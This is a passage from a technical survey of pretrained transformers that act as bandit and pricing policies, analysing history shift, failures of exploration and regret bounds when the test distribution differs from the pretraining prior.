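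With four environments, the transformer also had lower regret than posterior sampling in the 20-armed bandit and lower regret than posterior averaging in the linear bandit. Wang and colleagues conclude that it learned a new decision rule, which is greedier than posterior sampling but explores more than posterior averaging.

This conclusion calls for caution. When only four 20-armed bandits are possible, one or two pulls usually reveal which one it is, so the gap must come from the first few rounds. On the first pull, posterior sampling takes the best arm of a randomly chosen environment and loses about 1.40 units of reward on average. A greedy rule would take the arm with the highest average across all four and lose about 0.93, a one-time advantage of around half a unit. Under the continuous prior of the main experiment, all arms look the same at the start, so even this advantage disappears.

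The posterior formulas for the bandits also leave out a factor of 2. Their exponent is $-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum(o - r)^2$, where $o$ is the observed reward, $r$ the environment's average reward and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, but a Gaussian exponent has $2\sigma^2$ in the denominator. If the code uses the same formula, the "exact" rule counts every observation twice and is overconfident.

A better test would be to run exact Thompson sampling in the main bandit experiment. With normally distributed average rewards and noise, each arm's posterior has a simple closed form even though the prior is continuous. If the transformer still outperformed this algorithm, knowing the prior could not explain its lead.

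Lee and colleagues' five-armed bandit comes close to this test. Their Thompson sampling baseline was given the noise level and a Gaussian prior with the same mean and variance as the true uniform one. They tuned the exploration bonus of their upper-confidence-bound baseline by hand. Over 500 rounds and 200 new environments, DPT had about the same regret as both baselines. In the offline test, it again matched Thompson sampling, did clearly better than picking the arm with the highest observed average, and did better than a cautious rule that penalises rarely tried arms.

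The model therefore matched an algorithm that had nearly the right prior and beat algorithms that had no prior. This suggests that most of its lead in the main experiments comes from prior knowledge, some from weak baselines, and little from better exploration. The comparison is tentative because the two papers differ in the number of arms and the horizon.

A pretrained model can learn to use structure shared by its training environments without being told what that structure is. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues used ten arms whose average rewards all depended on the same two hidden numbers, through features that stayed fixed across environments. They generated the training histories with ordinary Thompson sampling, which treats the arms as unrelated. The pretrained model did much better than Thompson sampling and came close to LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound algorithm that receives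 the features as an input. This was possible because the training labels were the true optimal arms, not the arms Thompson sampling chose. In theory, if the network fits its training distribution exactly, the regret bound over $K$ rounds falls from order $\sqrt{10K}$ to order $2\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms.

Equal regret doesn't prove that the model makes the same choices as Thompson sampling, and the bandit tests by Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier are a reason to doubt that it does.

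### Training histories and test histories

A network can also face unfamiliar inputs when the prior is exactly right. During pretraining, some rule $f$ picks the actions in each history. At test time the network picks them itself. The environments come from the same distribution $P$ in both cases, but the histories don't. This is history shift. Training minimises

$$L_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{H \sim (\gamma, f)} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(\pi(H_t), a_t^*\big) \right],$$

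while the test loss has $\pi$ in place of $f$ as the rule that generates the histories. Developers can't avoid this by choosing $f$ well at the start, because they don't yet know what the trained network will do.

History shift would often not harm an ideal network, because compliant collection rules, which use only the data seen so far, all lead to the same ideal DPT if they cover the same histories.

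This fails when the rule for collecting training data uses knowledge of which arm is best. Lee and colleagues trained one model on histories with extra pulls of the best arm, which received nearly two thirds of all training pulls on average. That model did well on fixed histories with many expert pulls. Their standard model, trained on histories where the extra pulls went to a random arm, still behaved like Thompson sampling.

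Wang and colleagues' initial training histories are not compliant by the same definition either. Their rule takes the optimal action and adds noise with probability $\min(1, 2/\sqrt{t})$ in round $t$. In the 20-armed bandit, the noise shifts the arm number by one or two places. For the first four rounds, the rule pulls a close neighbour of the best arm (or the best arm itself, if that arm is at the end of the row), and by round 100 it pulls the best arm 80% of the time. Each training history from this rule contains at most five different arms.

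A network trained only on these histories could learn that the best arm is always within two places of the first pull, which is false at test time. Suppose the best arm is number 3 and the network, with no data yet, happens to start with number 10. It would then favor arms 8, 9, 11 and 12 whatever reward it receives, because it treats its own arbitrary choice as evidence of where the best arm is. The earlier result that the same predictor is optimal for every collection rule doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to rules that use nothing but the history.

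### The distribution ratio

With compliant histories, history shift can still hurt because real networks are imperfect. Training controls the average error on the histories that $f$ produces, and the network may make large errors on histories that $f$ produces rarely. Lin and colleagues measure this problem with a distribution ratio,

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_E(a_t \mid H_t)}{f(a_t \mid H_t)}\right].$$

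Here $\pi_E$ is the policy that the network should learn to imitate, which for DPT is Thompson sampling. The expectation is over environments from the prior and histories that $\pi_E$ generates. The ratio equals 1 if $\pi_E$ and $f$ are identical, and it is large if $\pi_E$ often produces histories that are rare under $f$. It measures a difference between policies, unlike the density ratio between two distributions of environments.

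Lin and colleagues then bound the difference in total reward between the trained network and $\pi_E$. For rewards between −1 and 1, it is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$c\, T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}} \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N} T / \delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon} \right).$$

Here, $n$ is the number of training histories, $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many meaningfully different policies the network can represent, $\varepsilon$ is the error of the best of them, and $c$ is a constant. If the ratio doubles, the same guarantee requires twice as many histories, and the extra histories don't compensate for the $\varepsilon$ term.

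Algorithm distillation has a ratio of 1 because the algorithm it imitates also generated the histories. However, the network can't be expected to do better than that algorithm. DPT can do better than the rule that collected its data, but Wang and colleagues point out that its ratio can grow exponentially with the horizon, which makes the bound useless.

Suppose the training histories for the five-armed bandit come from uniform random play, which pulls each arm with probability 0.2. Once Thompson sampling has settled on an arm, it pulls that arm with probability close to 1. The ratio of a history's probability under Thompson sampling to its probability under random play then grows by a factor of almost 5 each round, or about $10^{70}$ over 100 rounds.

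Adding some Thompson sampling to the training histories helps, but how it is added matters a lot. If the collection rule chooses between Thompson sampling and uniform play by coin flip in every round, it pulls the arm Thompson sampling has settled on with probability 0.6. Each round then multiplies the ratio by up to 1.67, so 100 rounds can still bring it to about $10^{22}$. If half of the histories instead come entirely from Thompson sampling and the other half entirely from uniform play, the ratio can't exceed 2 at any horizon, because every history that Thompson sampling produces is at least half as common in training as it would be under Thompson sampling alone.

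Lee and colleagues trained their five-armed model on random histories without any such mixture, and it still performed well for 500 rounds. One likely reason is that they shuffled the rounds within each training history and gave the network no information about position, which left mostly how often each arm was pulled and which rewards it gave. There are about 2.7 billion ways to divide 500 pulls among five arms, and the random arm frequencies in the training data cover all of them. This keeps the ratio for unordered histories below roughly $10^{11}$.

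That is a large improvement, but 100,000 training samples are still far too few for a useful guarantee at this ratio, so the bound must be very pessimistic here. A model may still do well when the ratio is large, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

### Adding the model's own histories

Wang and colleagues' remedy for history shift is to let the network generate some of its own training histories.

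1. For the first 50 of 130 iterations, they train on histories from the fixed rule $f$, taken from a pool of a million samples.
2. In each later iteration, they draw new environments from the prior and let the current network act in them for the whole horizon.
3. The simulator labels these histories with the optimal actions, as before.
4. They train on a mixture of 640 histories from the network and 320 from the original pool, and repeat with the updated network.

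They keep the old histories because these take little compute to generate, while the network has to generate its own histories one action at a time. For comparison, they trained a second model on histories from $f$ alone for all 130 iterations. From iteration 50 onwards, the model trained on the mixture had clearly lower test regret in pricing, the linear bandit and the inventory problem. The same was true of the DPT architecture in the 20-armed bandit.

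These tests show that the remedy works, but they probably exaggerate how much ordinary history shift hurts performance. The rule $f$ reveals the optimal action, so the comparison model learned from misleading evidence that a compliant rule would not have produced. Wang and colleagues also tried an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which is compliant, as the collection rule, and final performance was similar. However, that test varied only $f$ and kept the mixed phase. None of the tests included a model trained only on compliant histories for comparison.

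Training a model on its own output could also be unstable, since each update changes the data for the next. Wang and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network avoids this problem, because the same function is best whichever version of the network generated the histories. They saw no oscillation in their experiments.

They also give a bound on the test loss. Let $\kappa$ be the share of training histories that come from $f$, $\hat\theta$ the final network, and $\tilde\theta$ the earlier version that generated the other histories. Leaving out terms that shrink as the training set grows, the test loss is at most the training loss plus a term of order

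$$\kappa T\, \mathbb{E}\big[W_1(f, \hat\theta)\big] + (1-\kappa)\, T\, \mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\tilde\theta, \hat\theta)\big].$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of histories that two rules produce in the same environment. It is the smallest average distance that one rule's histories must be moved to turn them into the other's. Unlike the distribution ratio, it stays moderate when the two rules produce histories that are close but never identical, for example prices of 1.50 and 1.51.

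The second distance is small if the network has almost stopped changing. The bound then improves as $\kappa$ falls. But it also contains a constant for how much a small change in the history can change the loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this constant could be very large for a transformer, and they present the bound as an illustration, not a prediction of test error.

They tested four values of $\kappa$ in the 20-armed bandit. The third column uses the argument about whole histories above to give the largest possible distribution ratio if the version of the network that generates the histories already behaves like the final version.

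| Histories from $f$ | Histories from the network | Largest possible ratio | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 | Good |
| 33% | 67% | 1.5 | Good |
| 66% | 34% | 2.9 | Good |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | Worse |

So the exact share matters little as long as the network generates at least about a third of the histories. Neither theoretical result predicts where performance starts to drop. Performance may also have declined at 90% simply because the network generated too few histories, only 96 per iteration if the total stayed at 960. Repeating the test at the same share with ten times as many histories would show whether the proportion or the absolute number matters.

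### When the ideal predictor never explores

Getting closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor isn't always good. Wang and colleagues construct problems in which the Bayes-optimal predictor under squared loss has linear regret, meaning it keeps losing about the same amount in every round.

One of them uses the two demand curves from the earlier pricing example, $2 - a$ and $0.8 - 0.2a$, with equal probability. Their best prices are 1 and 2, so the predictor charges the posterior mean of 1.5. At this price, average demand is 0.5 under both curves. Sales therefore have the same distribution in both environments, so the posterior stays at 50% and the price never changes. The seller earns 0.25 less per round than at the best price under the first curve, and 0.05 less under the second.

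This can't happen in ordinary prediction problems, because the examples don't depend on earlier predictions and the posterior usually concentrates on the truth. Here, the price the predictor sets determines what it can learn.

The predictor can also get stuck when the starting probabilities are unequal. Suppose the prior gives the first curve 60% and the second curve is the true one. The first price is then 1.4, which is slightly informative. On average, the evidence favours the second curve and pushes the price up towards 1.5. But sales provide less information as the price approaches 1.5, so the predictor tends to get stuck before it reaches the right answer. Wang and colleagues credit the idea behind their examples to work on pricing by Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012).

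Their other example is a linear bandit in which the hidden vector is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The predictor always plays (0.5, 0.5) and receives 0.5 per round on average in both environments, which is 0.5 less than the best action would. As printed, the example allows all actions in a square, where (1, 1) would be optimal in both environments. The example works if actions must lie in the unit disc, as they do in the experiments.

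When the set of actions is finite, a network trained with cross-entropy loss outputs probabilities, and sampling from them makes it explore automatically. If the seller can only charge 1 or 2, the ideal network starts by choosing between them at random. Average demand differs by 0.4 between the two curves at either price, so every sale is informative. With a noise variance of 1, about 40 sales are enough on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct curve. But as with the safe arm earlier, the network never chooses an action that is optimal in none of the environments, even if that action would immediately reveal which environment it is in.

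For continuous actions, Wang and colleagues reply that a trained network is never exactly equal to the ideal predictor, and that its small errors act as exploration. They prove that, for a prior over $k$ environments, regret is at most of order

$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\, T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}},$$

ignoring logarithms of $T$. The first quantity, $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$, is the most reward per round that the network loses relative to the ideal predictor. $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is the least information that each action gives, on average, for telling the true environment from any other. Larger errors usually increase both.

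The proof assumes that every action gives at least this much information, so it doesn't show that real errors are large enough. In the paper's illustration, the errors are uniform between −1 and 1 in each coordinate, which is as large as the actions. More realistic errors may add little information over a short horizon. In the pricing example, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the price of 1.5 shift the log-odds towards the true curve by only 0.0032 per round. Over 100 rounds, this alone would raise the probability of the true curve from 50% to about 58%. Learning speeds up once the posterior has moved and the price moves with it, but this can take a long time.

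Wang and colleagues saw no linear regret from the trained transformer in any of their experiments. For two of the four problems, this is weak evidence that the transformer's errors provide enough exploration. In the standard inventory problem, the seller observes demand regardless of how much it stocks, so it doesn't need to explore. In pricing, the market features change every round, so the price varies even without deliberate experiments.

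In the linear bandit, the hidden vector is at first equally likely to point in any direction, so the ideal output under absolute loss is the centre of the disc, the action (0, 0). The reward for that action is pure noise, so the posterior never changes, and an ideal predictor would play (0, 0) in every round and have a regret of 100 after 100 rounds. The trained transformer had lower regret than both cold-start baselines on this problem, so it can't have been a close copy of the ideal predictor. It learned only because it deviated from that predictor, whether through random errors or habits left over from the training histories. Developers who don't want to rely on these deviations can add exploration deliberately, for example by replacing a small fraction of the network's actions with random ones, which Wang and colleagues mention as a simple fix.

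## What can be guaranteed when the test distribution shifts but stays within the support?

When the test distribution $Q$ differs from the pretraining prior $P$ but stays within the support of $P$, the frozen policy acts the same way in each environment as before, and only the frequencies of the environments change. A guarantee must bound how much this change can raise average regret, and the bound depends heavily on how one measures the distance between $P$ and $Q$.

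### Density ratio, total variation and chi-squared

Write $p$ and $q$ for the densities of the two distributions. The guarantees below use these measures:

$$C = \sup_\gamma \frac{q(\gamma)}{p(\gamma)}, \qquad \mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\int |q - p|\, d\gamma, \qquad \chi^2 = \int \frac{q^2}{p}\, d\gamma - 1.$$

The density ratio $C$ is the largest value, over all environments, of $q/p$, the test density divided by the prior density. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is also the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Chi-squared divergence, plus one, is the average of $q/p$ over the test distribution, so a few environments with a very high ratio affect it less than they affect $C$.

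In the running example, the training averages of all five arms are uniform between 0 and 1. The table gives the distances for three test distributions.

| Test averages uniform between | Density ratio | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 32 | 0.97 | 31 |
| 0 and 1.1 | Infinite | 0.38 | Infinite |

In the second row, each arm's average is limited to half its original range, where its density doubles. With five arms, the ratio of test density to prior density is $2^5 = 32$. Only one training environment in 32 has all its averages in that half, so the distance is $1 - 1/32$. In the third row, the test density is $1/1.1^5 \approx 0.62$ wherever the prior is positive, so about 62% of test environments fall within the prior's support. The other 38% have at least one arm whose average is above 1, where the prior density is zero.

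The density ratio and total variation distance thus rank the last two shifts in opposite orders. Total variation measures how much probability has moved, whether to environments that are rare under the prior or to ones that are impossible under it. The density ratio is infinite if the test distribution puts any probability where the prior has none. A density ratio of at most $C$ bounds the other two measures, with $\mathrm{TV} \le 1 - 1/C$ and $\chi^2 \le C - 1$, but a small total variation distance does not bound the ratio.

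### Regret grows by at most the density ratio

Regret is never negative, so a bound on average test regret takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{Regret}] = \int \frac{q(\gamma)}{p(\gamma)}\, \text{Regret}(\gamma)\, p(\gamma)\, d\gamma \;\le\; C\, \mathbb{E}_P[\text{Regret}].$$

Lee and colleagues use this step to extend their theory to shifted test environments. For Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a 2013 theorem of Osband, Russo and Van Roy limits the regret of posterior sampling with the correct prior. An ideal DPT acts like posterior sampling, so over $K$ episodes its average test regret is at most of order

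$$C\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK},$$

ignoring logarithms. Regret per episode still falls towards zero as $K$ grows, and the shift only multiplies it by a constant.

This result assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly, but the one-line inequality holds for any frozen policy, and developers can estimate the average regret under $P$ in simulation. By the same reasoning, if the policy encounters a history it handles badly in 1% of environments drawn from the training prior, it does so in at most $C$% of test environments.

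The bound is often too loose to use. Suppose a policy's regret over 500 rounds is 150 in 1% of the training environments and 12 in the rest, for an average of 13.4. Multiplying by a density ratio of 32 gives a bound of 428 on test regret. But when the five arms' mean rewards lie between 0.5 and 1, even always picking the worst arm gives an average regret of only 167, and random play gives 83. For the bound to guarantee better results than random play, the policy's average training regret would have to be below 2.6.

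The bound is so loose because it allows for all the training regret coming from the 1 in 32 environments that make up the test distribution. A developer who knows only that the ratio is at most $C$ can get a tighter bound from the regrets of individual training environments. The worst such $Q$ puts all its weight on the fraction $1/C$ of training environments with the highest regret. In the example, the worst 1 in 32 consists of the 1% with regret 150 and about 2% with regret 12, so the true maximum average regret is 56. A developer who knows $Q$ itself doesn't need a bound, because they can simulate environments from $Q$ and measure the average regret directly.

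### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

The density-ratio bound limits total regret and doesn't isolate the cost of the wrong prior. Simchowitz and colleagues bound this cost for Thompson sampling. Let $B$ be the largest possible gap between the best and worst arm's average in a test environment. Over $T$ rounds, the expected rewards of Thompson sampling with prior $Q$ and with prior $P$ satisfy

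$$\big|R(Q, \pi_Q) - R(Q, \pi_P)\big| \;\le\; 2\,T^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \cdot B.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of arms or on the shape of either prior. The proof compares two copies of the algorithm, one with each prior, in the same test environment.

1. Each copy draws an environment from its own posterior. If the two posteriors are a distance $d$ apart, the copies can share their randomness so that they draw the same environment with probability $1 - d$. They then take different actions with probability at most $d$.
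2. After some histories the two posteriors may be far apart. But their average distance, over histories that the correct copy produces in test environments, is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.
3. In each round, the copies therefore separate with probability at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, and over $T$ rounds they separate with probability at most $2T\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.
4. Separated copies can differ by at most $B$ per round, or $TB$ in total. Multiplying this by the probability of separation gives the bound.

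The second step compares three joint distributions of environments and histories. The first draws an environment from $Q$ and then generates a history with the correct copy. The second does the same with an environment from $P$. An environment generates histories in the same way whichever prior it came from, so these two distributions are exactly $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ apart. The third is a hybrid that takes its history from the first distribution and then draws an environment from the posterior under $P$. It differs from the second only in how often each history occurs, so these two are at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ apart. By the triangle inequality, the first distribution and the hybrid are at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ apart. Both have the same distribution of histories, so the distance between them is the average distance between the posteriors under $Q$ and $P$.

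Step 4 overcounts slightly, since copies that separate in round 400 of 500 can differ in at most 101 rounds. Counting only the rounds from the separation onward replaces $2T^2$ with $T(T+1)$.

### When the bound is informative

Two policies can never differ by more than $TB$ in total reward, so the bound says something new only if

$$2\,T^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B < TB, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \mathrm{TV} < \frac{1}{2T}.$$

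Over 500 rounds, the distance between the pretraining and test distributions has to be below 0.001 for the bound on lost reward to be smaller than the largest possible loss. Raising the upper limit of the five test averages from 1 to 1.0002 already reaches this threshold. For an upper limit of 1.1, the bound is about 208,500, although no policy can lose more than 550. Even for the mildest shift in the table, with averages between 0 and 0.99, the distance is about 50 times the threshold. The density-ratio bound limits the increase in regret for this shift to 5%.

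When the arms' averages are normally distributed, the gap between them has no maximum, so Simchowitz and colleagues replace $B$ with a term that depends on the spread of the averages and grows slowly with the number of arms. In the 20-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues, moving the prior mean of a single arm by 0.0025 produces a total variation distance of 0.001. At that distance, this version of the guarantee allows a loss of about 436 over 100 rounds, more than the roughly 187 that random play loses.

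For larger shifts, a cruder argument gives a better result. Total regret lies between 0 and $TB$, where $B$ now has to cover the training environments too, and so its average can't rise by more than $TB$ times the total variation distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{Regret}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\text{Regret}] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\cdot TB.$$

Like the density-ratio bound, this bound holds for any frozen policy. It also limits the extra regret caused by the wrong prior, since that can't exceed the policy's total regret. For an upper limit of 1.1 and the policy with average regret 13.4, the bound is 222. That is still more than the 183 that random play loses, but it is almost 1,000 times smaller than 208,500.

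The quadratic bound is better when the distance is tiny, because it goes to zero as $P$ approaches $Q$, while the cruder bound never falls below the regret under $P$. With a regret of 2 over ten rounds and $B = 1$, the quadratic bound is smaller at distances below about 0.01. With a regret of 13.4 over 500 rounds, it is smaller only at distances below about 0.00003.

Simchowitz and colleagues also had short horizons in mind. They study a learner that estimates the prior from earlier tasks and then runs Thompson sampling with the estimate. They bound how much reward the learner can lose because of a given error in the estimated prior. One of their simulations had six arms in two correlated groups and ten rounds per task. A learner that estimated the prior's means and correlations from 5,000 exploratory tasks came close to the reward of Thompson sampling with the true prior, while a learner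 that estimated only the means levelled off at a much lower reward.

### Can the quadratic bound be improved?

Without further assumptions, the upper bound can be improved only by a constant factor. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a bandit in which a wrong prior reduces the total reward by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\, T^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV} \cdot B$, a quarter of their upper bound. The bandit has many more arms than rounds, and its rewards have no noise. One ordinary arm, chosen at random, gives a reward of almost 1, while the other ordinary arms give almost nothing. There is also a special arm, which with a small probability $\varepsilon$ is the best arm and gives exactly 1. Otherwise it gives a tiny reward whose exact size identifies the good ordinary arm.

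Thompson sampling with the correct prior pulls the special arm with probability about $\varepsilon$ in each round, because that arm might be the best. It usually isn't, but its reward identifies the good arm, which the algorithm then pulls for the rest of the run. The wrong prior gives zero probability to the special arm being the best, so Thompson sampling with that prior never pulls it and has too few rounds to find the good arm by trial and error. The expected loss from using the wrong prior is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$, the sum over all rounds of $\varepsilon$ times the number of rounds remaining.

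The wrong prior in this example excludes some test environments, so the test distribution extends outside the prior's support. But the same kind of loss occurs when the test distribution stays within the support. If the wrong prior gives the special arm probability $\varepsilon/2$ of being the best, the density ratio is only 2 and the total variation distance is $\varepsilon/2$. Thompson sampling then tries the special arm half as often as it should, and the loss is still half of $T^2$ times the distance.

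Simchowitz and colleagues themselves call this prior "rather contrived". Their simpler example with win-or-lose rewards has two arms. In the true environment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 half the time and arm 2 always gives 0. The wrong prior assigns probability 0.001 to an environment in which arm 2 always gives 1. Pulls of arm 1 carry no information about arm 2, so Thompson sampling with the wrong prior has a 0.1% chance of trying arm 2 in each round, and a 39% chance of trying it at least once in 500 rounds. The two copies of the algorithm therefore choose different arms quite often, as the proof allows. But a single pull of arm 2 rules out the environment in which it always gives 1, and that pull loses only 0.5 in expected reward, so the expected loss over all 500 rounds is only 0.2.

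The quadratic bound for this example is 250, which is all the reward at stake. The density ratio is 1.001 and the policy's average regret under its own prior is 0.39, so the density-ratio bound is also 0.39, within a factor of two of the actual regret. The wrong prior causes little regret here because one observation corrects it, and the quadratic bound cannot account for such corrections.

### Which pretrained policies the bound covers

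Simchowitz and colleagues prove their bound, with an extra factor of $n$, for every algorithm whose action probabilities change by at most $n$ times the change in its posterior. Thompson sampling has $n = 1$, and a version that draws $k$ environments and pulls the arm with the highest average reward in any of them has $n = k$. The result also extends to problems with side information and to Markov decision processes, but it can't cover every Bayesian algorithm. For example, if a rule always pulls arm 1 whenever the prior gives any probability to arm 1 being the best, a negligible change in the prior can change its behavior drastically.

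The bound covers an ideal DPT trained with cross-entropy, which acts like Thompson sampling, but not an ideal network trained with squared loss, which outputs a posterior mean. A small change in the posterior moves that network's price from, say, 1.38 to 1.39. Because each posterior leads to a single price, the two resulting policies are as far apart as possible in total variation distance, even though their prices are nearly equal. The pricing model of Wang and colleagues uses squared loss, so a guarantee for it would need a distance that is small when prices are close.

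Real networks also deviate from exact Thompson sampling. Suppose a network's action probabilities differ from those of Thompson sampling by $\eta$ in total variation, on average over the rounds and histories that Thompson sampling with the same prior produces in the test environments. Steps 3 and 4 of the proof then add $T^2 \eta B$ to the bound. With $\eta = 0.001$ and 500 rounds, this is $250B$, half of the largest possible loss, not counting the effect of the prior shift.

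### A single fixed environment

Most users face one particular environment and care little about an average over many. The test distribution $Q$ is then a single point, which has probability zero under a continuous prior. The density ratio is therefore infinite and the total variation distance is 1, even if the environment lies in the middle of the support, so none of the bounds above apply. Average regret under $P$ limits how common bad environments are, since at most 1 in 10 environments drawn from $P$ can have regret above ten times the average. But the user's environment could still be one of them.

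One fix is to consider a small neighbourhood $U$ of the user's environment. The density ratio between the prior restricted to $U$ and the full prior is $1/P(U)$, so the average regret over $U$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_P[\text{Regret}]/P(U)$. The remaining step is to show that regret in the user's environment is close to this average.

Noise helps with this step. Suppose no arm's average differs by more than $r$ between two environments, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the distributions of histories that a policy produces in the two environments differ by at most $r\sqrt{T}/(2\sigma)$ in total variation. In the running example, with $\sigma = 0.3$ and 500 rounds, keeping this bound at 0.1 requires $r \approx 0.0027$. The prior probability that all five averages fall within 0.0027 of the given ones is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, so the argument multiplies average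 regret by about $2 \times 10^{11}$. Without noise, the histories would differ with certainty, and the argument would also need the network to respond similarly to similar histories.

The neighbourhood argument gives a much better bound for Bayesian prediction. Given the arms pulled, the probability that the prior assigns to a sequence of rewards is at least $P(U)$ times the average probability that environments in $U$ assign to it. In log loss, the factor $1/P(U)$ becomes an added term, $\log(1/P(U))$. For every environment well inside the support in the example, the exact Bayesian forecast of the rewards has a total log loss over 500 rounds at most about 26 higher than that of a forecaster who knows the true environment, or 0.05 per round.

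However, it concerns only forecasts of the rewards that the policy sees. In the pricing example with two demand curves, the seller who always charges 1.5 predicts sales perfectly but never learns the best price. A similar argument for decisions would have to show that the policy collects data that distinguish good actions from bad ones. Thompson sampling has regret guarantees in every fixed environment. Simchowitz and colleagues note that one can read these as protection against any degree of prior misspecification, but that they focus on relatively long horizons.

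### Uniform prediction error over a chi-squared ball

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a stronger guarantee for prediction. In their setting, each environment is an unknown function. The history is $n$ noisy input-output examples, and the transformer predicts the output for a new input. Training uses squared loss, so the ideal network outputs the posterior mean.

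Let $R$ be the largest absolute value of the unknown functions, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be the average squared difference between the trained network and the ideal one on training tasks. Ma and colleagues show that the network's squared error on test tasks, beyond the unavoidable noise, is at most

$$4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(Q,P) + 1\big)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\text{squared error of the ideal network}\big].$$

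The first term comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It covers the possibility that the network deviates from the ideal mostly on tasks that are rare in training and common in the test. In the running example, test averages between 0.5 and 1 give a chi-squared divergence of 31, which increases this term by a factor of $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. Better training can offset this increase by reducing $\mathcal{E}$ by a factor of 32.

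The second term doesn't contain the distance between $P$ and $Q$. Ma and colleagues bound the ideal network's error separately for each task in the support, using a theory of how fast posteriors concentrate on the truth. For functions of $d$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$, the error falls at the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d)}$, which is faster for smoother functions. The rate depends on the smoothness of the test functions, even though the training data mix several levels of smoothness and the network isn't given the level at test time.

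Together, these results give the same rate for every test distribution within a fixed chi-squared distance $\kappa$ of the training tasks with the same smoothness. However, the network and the training set must grow with $\kappa$, by an amount the theorem doesn't specify. Ma and colleagues also prove that when the density ratio is bounded, no method can achieve a faster rate, even if it is given the test distribution. In this setting, a wrong prior can therefore change the constant but not the rate.

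In simulations, a 24-layer transformer received 30 examples of functions with five inputs that depended on only one combination of those inputs. Its error was nearly the same with and without a shift in the test functions, at all four levels of smoothness tested.

This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to decisions, where the posterior may never concentrate. For the seller who always charges 1.5, the second term would stay large no matter how many rounds passed, even with the right prior. The first term would also have to change. The policy produces its own histories, so $\mathcal{E}$ would have to include the history shift from the previous section.

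### Success rates and stopping times

For policies that decide when to stop, Russo and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions, penalizing each query makes it possible to find the policy that reaches a target success rate of $1-\delta$ with the fewest queries. After each observation, the ideal policy compares the posterior probability that its current recommendation is good enough with what further queries would add, minus their penalty. This posterior comes from the training prior.

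When the prior shifts, a frozen policy still stops after the same histories, but the chance of success calculated under the training prior $P$ is no longer correct. Suppose the policy stops after a history that gives its recommendation a 95% chance of success under $P$. If the environments in which the recommendation fails are nine times as common, relative to the others, under the test distribution $Q$, the true chance of success after the same history is 68%.

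The arguments for regret also limit the damage here, because failure probabilities and stopping times are never negative:

$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{failure}) \le \min\{C\delta,\; \delta + \mathrm{TV}\}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[\tau] \le \min\{C\,\mathbb{E}_P[\tau],\; \mathbb{E}_P[\tau] + \mathrm{TV}\cdot t_{\max}\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of queries and $t_{\max}$ is the maximum allowed. These inequalities hold for any frozen policy that reaches its target on the training prior, even if it is imperfectly trained.

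One of Russo and colleagues' test problems is a noisy binary search for a point whose $d$ coordinates are uniform between −1 and 1. If the test points have only positive coordinates, the density ratio is $2^d$. A policy that meets a 90% success target on the prior then fails at most 20% of the time in one dimension and at most 80% in three, but in four dimensions the bound exceeds 100%. The actual failure rate may not rise at all, because flipping the sign of any coordinate leaves the problem unchanged, and a policy that respects this symmetry fails equally often for every combination of signs.

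### If some test environments leave the support

If the test distribution puts any probability outside the support of the training prior, the density ratio and the chi-squared divergence are infinite, and the bounds that use them give no guarantee. Bounds based on total variation remain valid, but the total variation distance is at least the share of test environments outside the support, and it is 1 if all of them are outside. Ma and colleagues list a shift in the support among the cases in which further training on the new task may help.

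The quadratic bound holds even when the test environment produces histories that are impossible under $P$, for which Bayes' rule gives no posterior. Such histories occur with probability at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, so the bound holds even if the algorithm performs as badly as possible on them.

One can still get a useful guarantee if few test environments are outside. Let $m$ be their share, and let $C_{\text{in}}$ be the density ratio between the remaining test environments and the prior. Then

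$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{Regret}] \;\le\; (1-m)\, C_{\text{in}}\, \mathbb{E}_P[\text{Regret}] + m\,TB.$$

If the five test averages are uniform between 0 and 1.002, about 1% of the environments have an arm above 1 and so fall outside the support. The other 99% follow the prior exactly, so $C_{\text{in}} = 1$. For the policy with an average regret of 13.4 over 500 rounds, the bound is 18.2. If the upper limit is 1.1 instead, 38% of the environments fall outside the support and the bound is 217. Almost all of that comes from assuming the largest possible regret in every environment outside the support.

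## What does the learned policy do when the test environment lies outside the support?

Most of the guarantees above either don't cover environments outside the support or are worst-case bounds there. Bayes' rule is more specific because it determines what an exact posterior sampler would do in an environment that its prior excludes. A trained network may not do the same, since its training includes almost no histories like those such an environment would produce.

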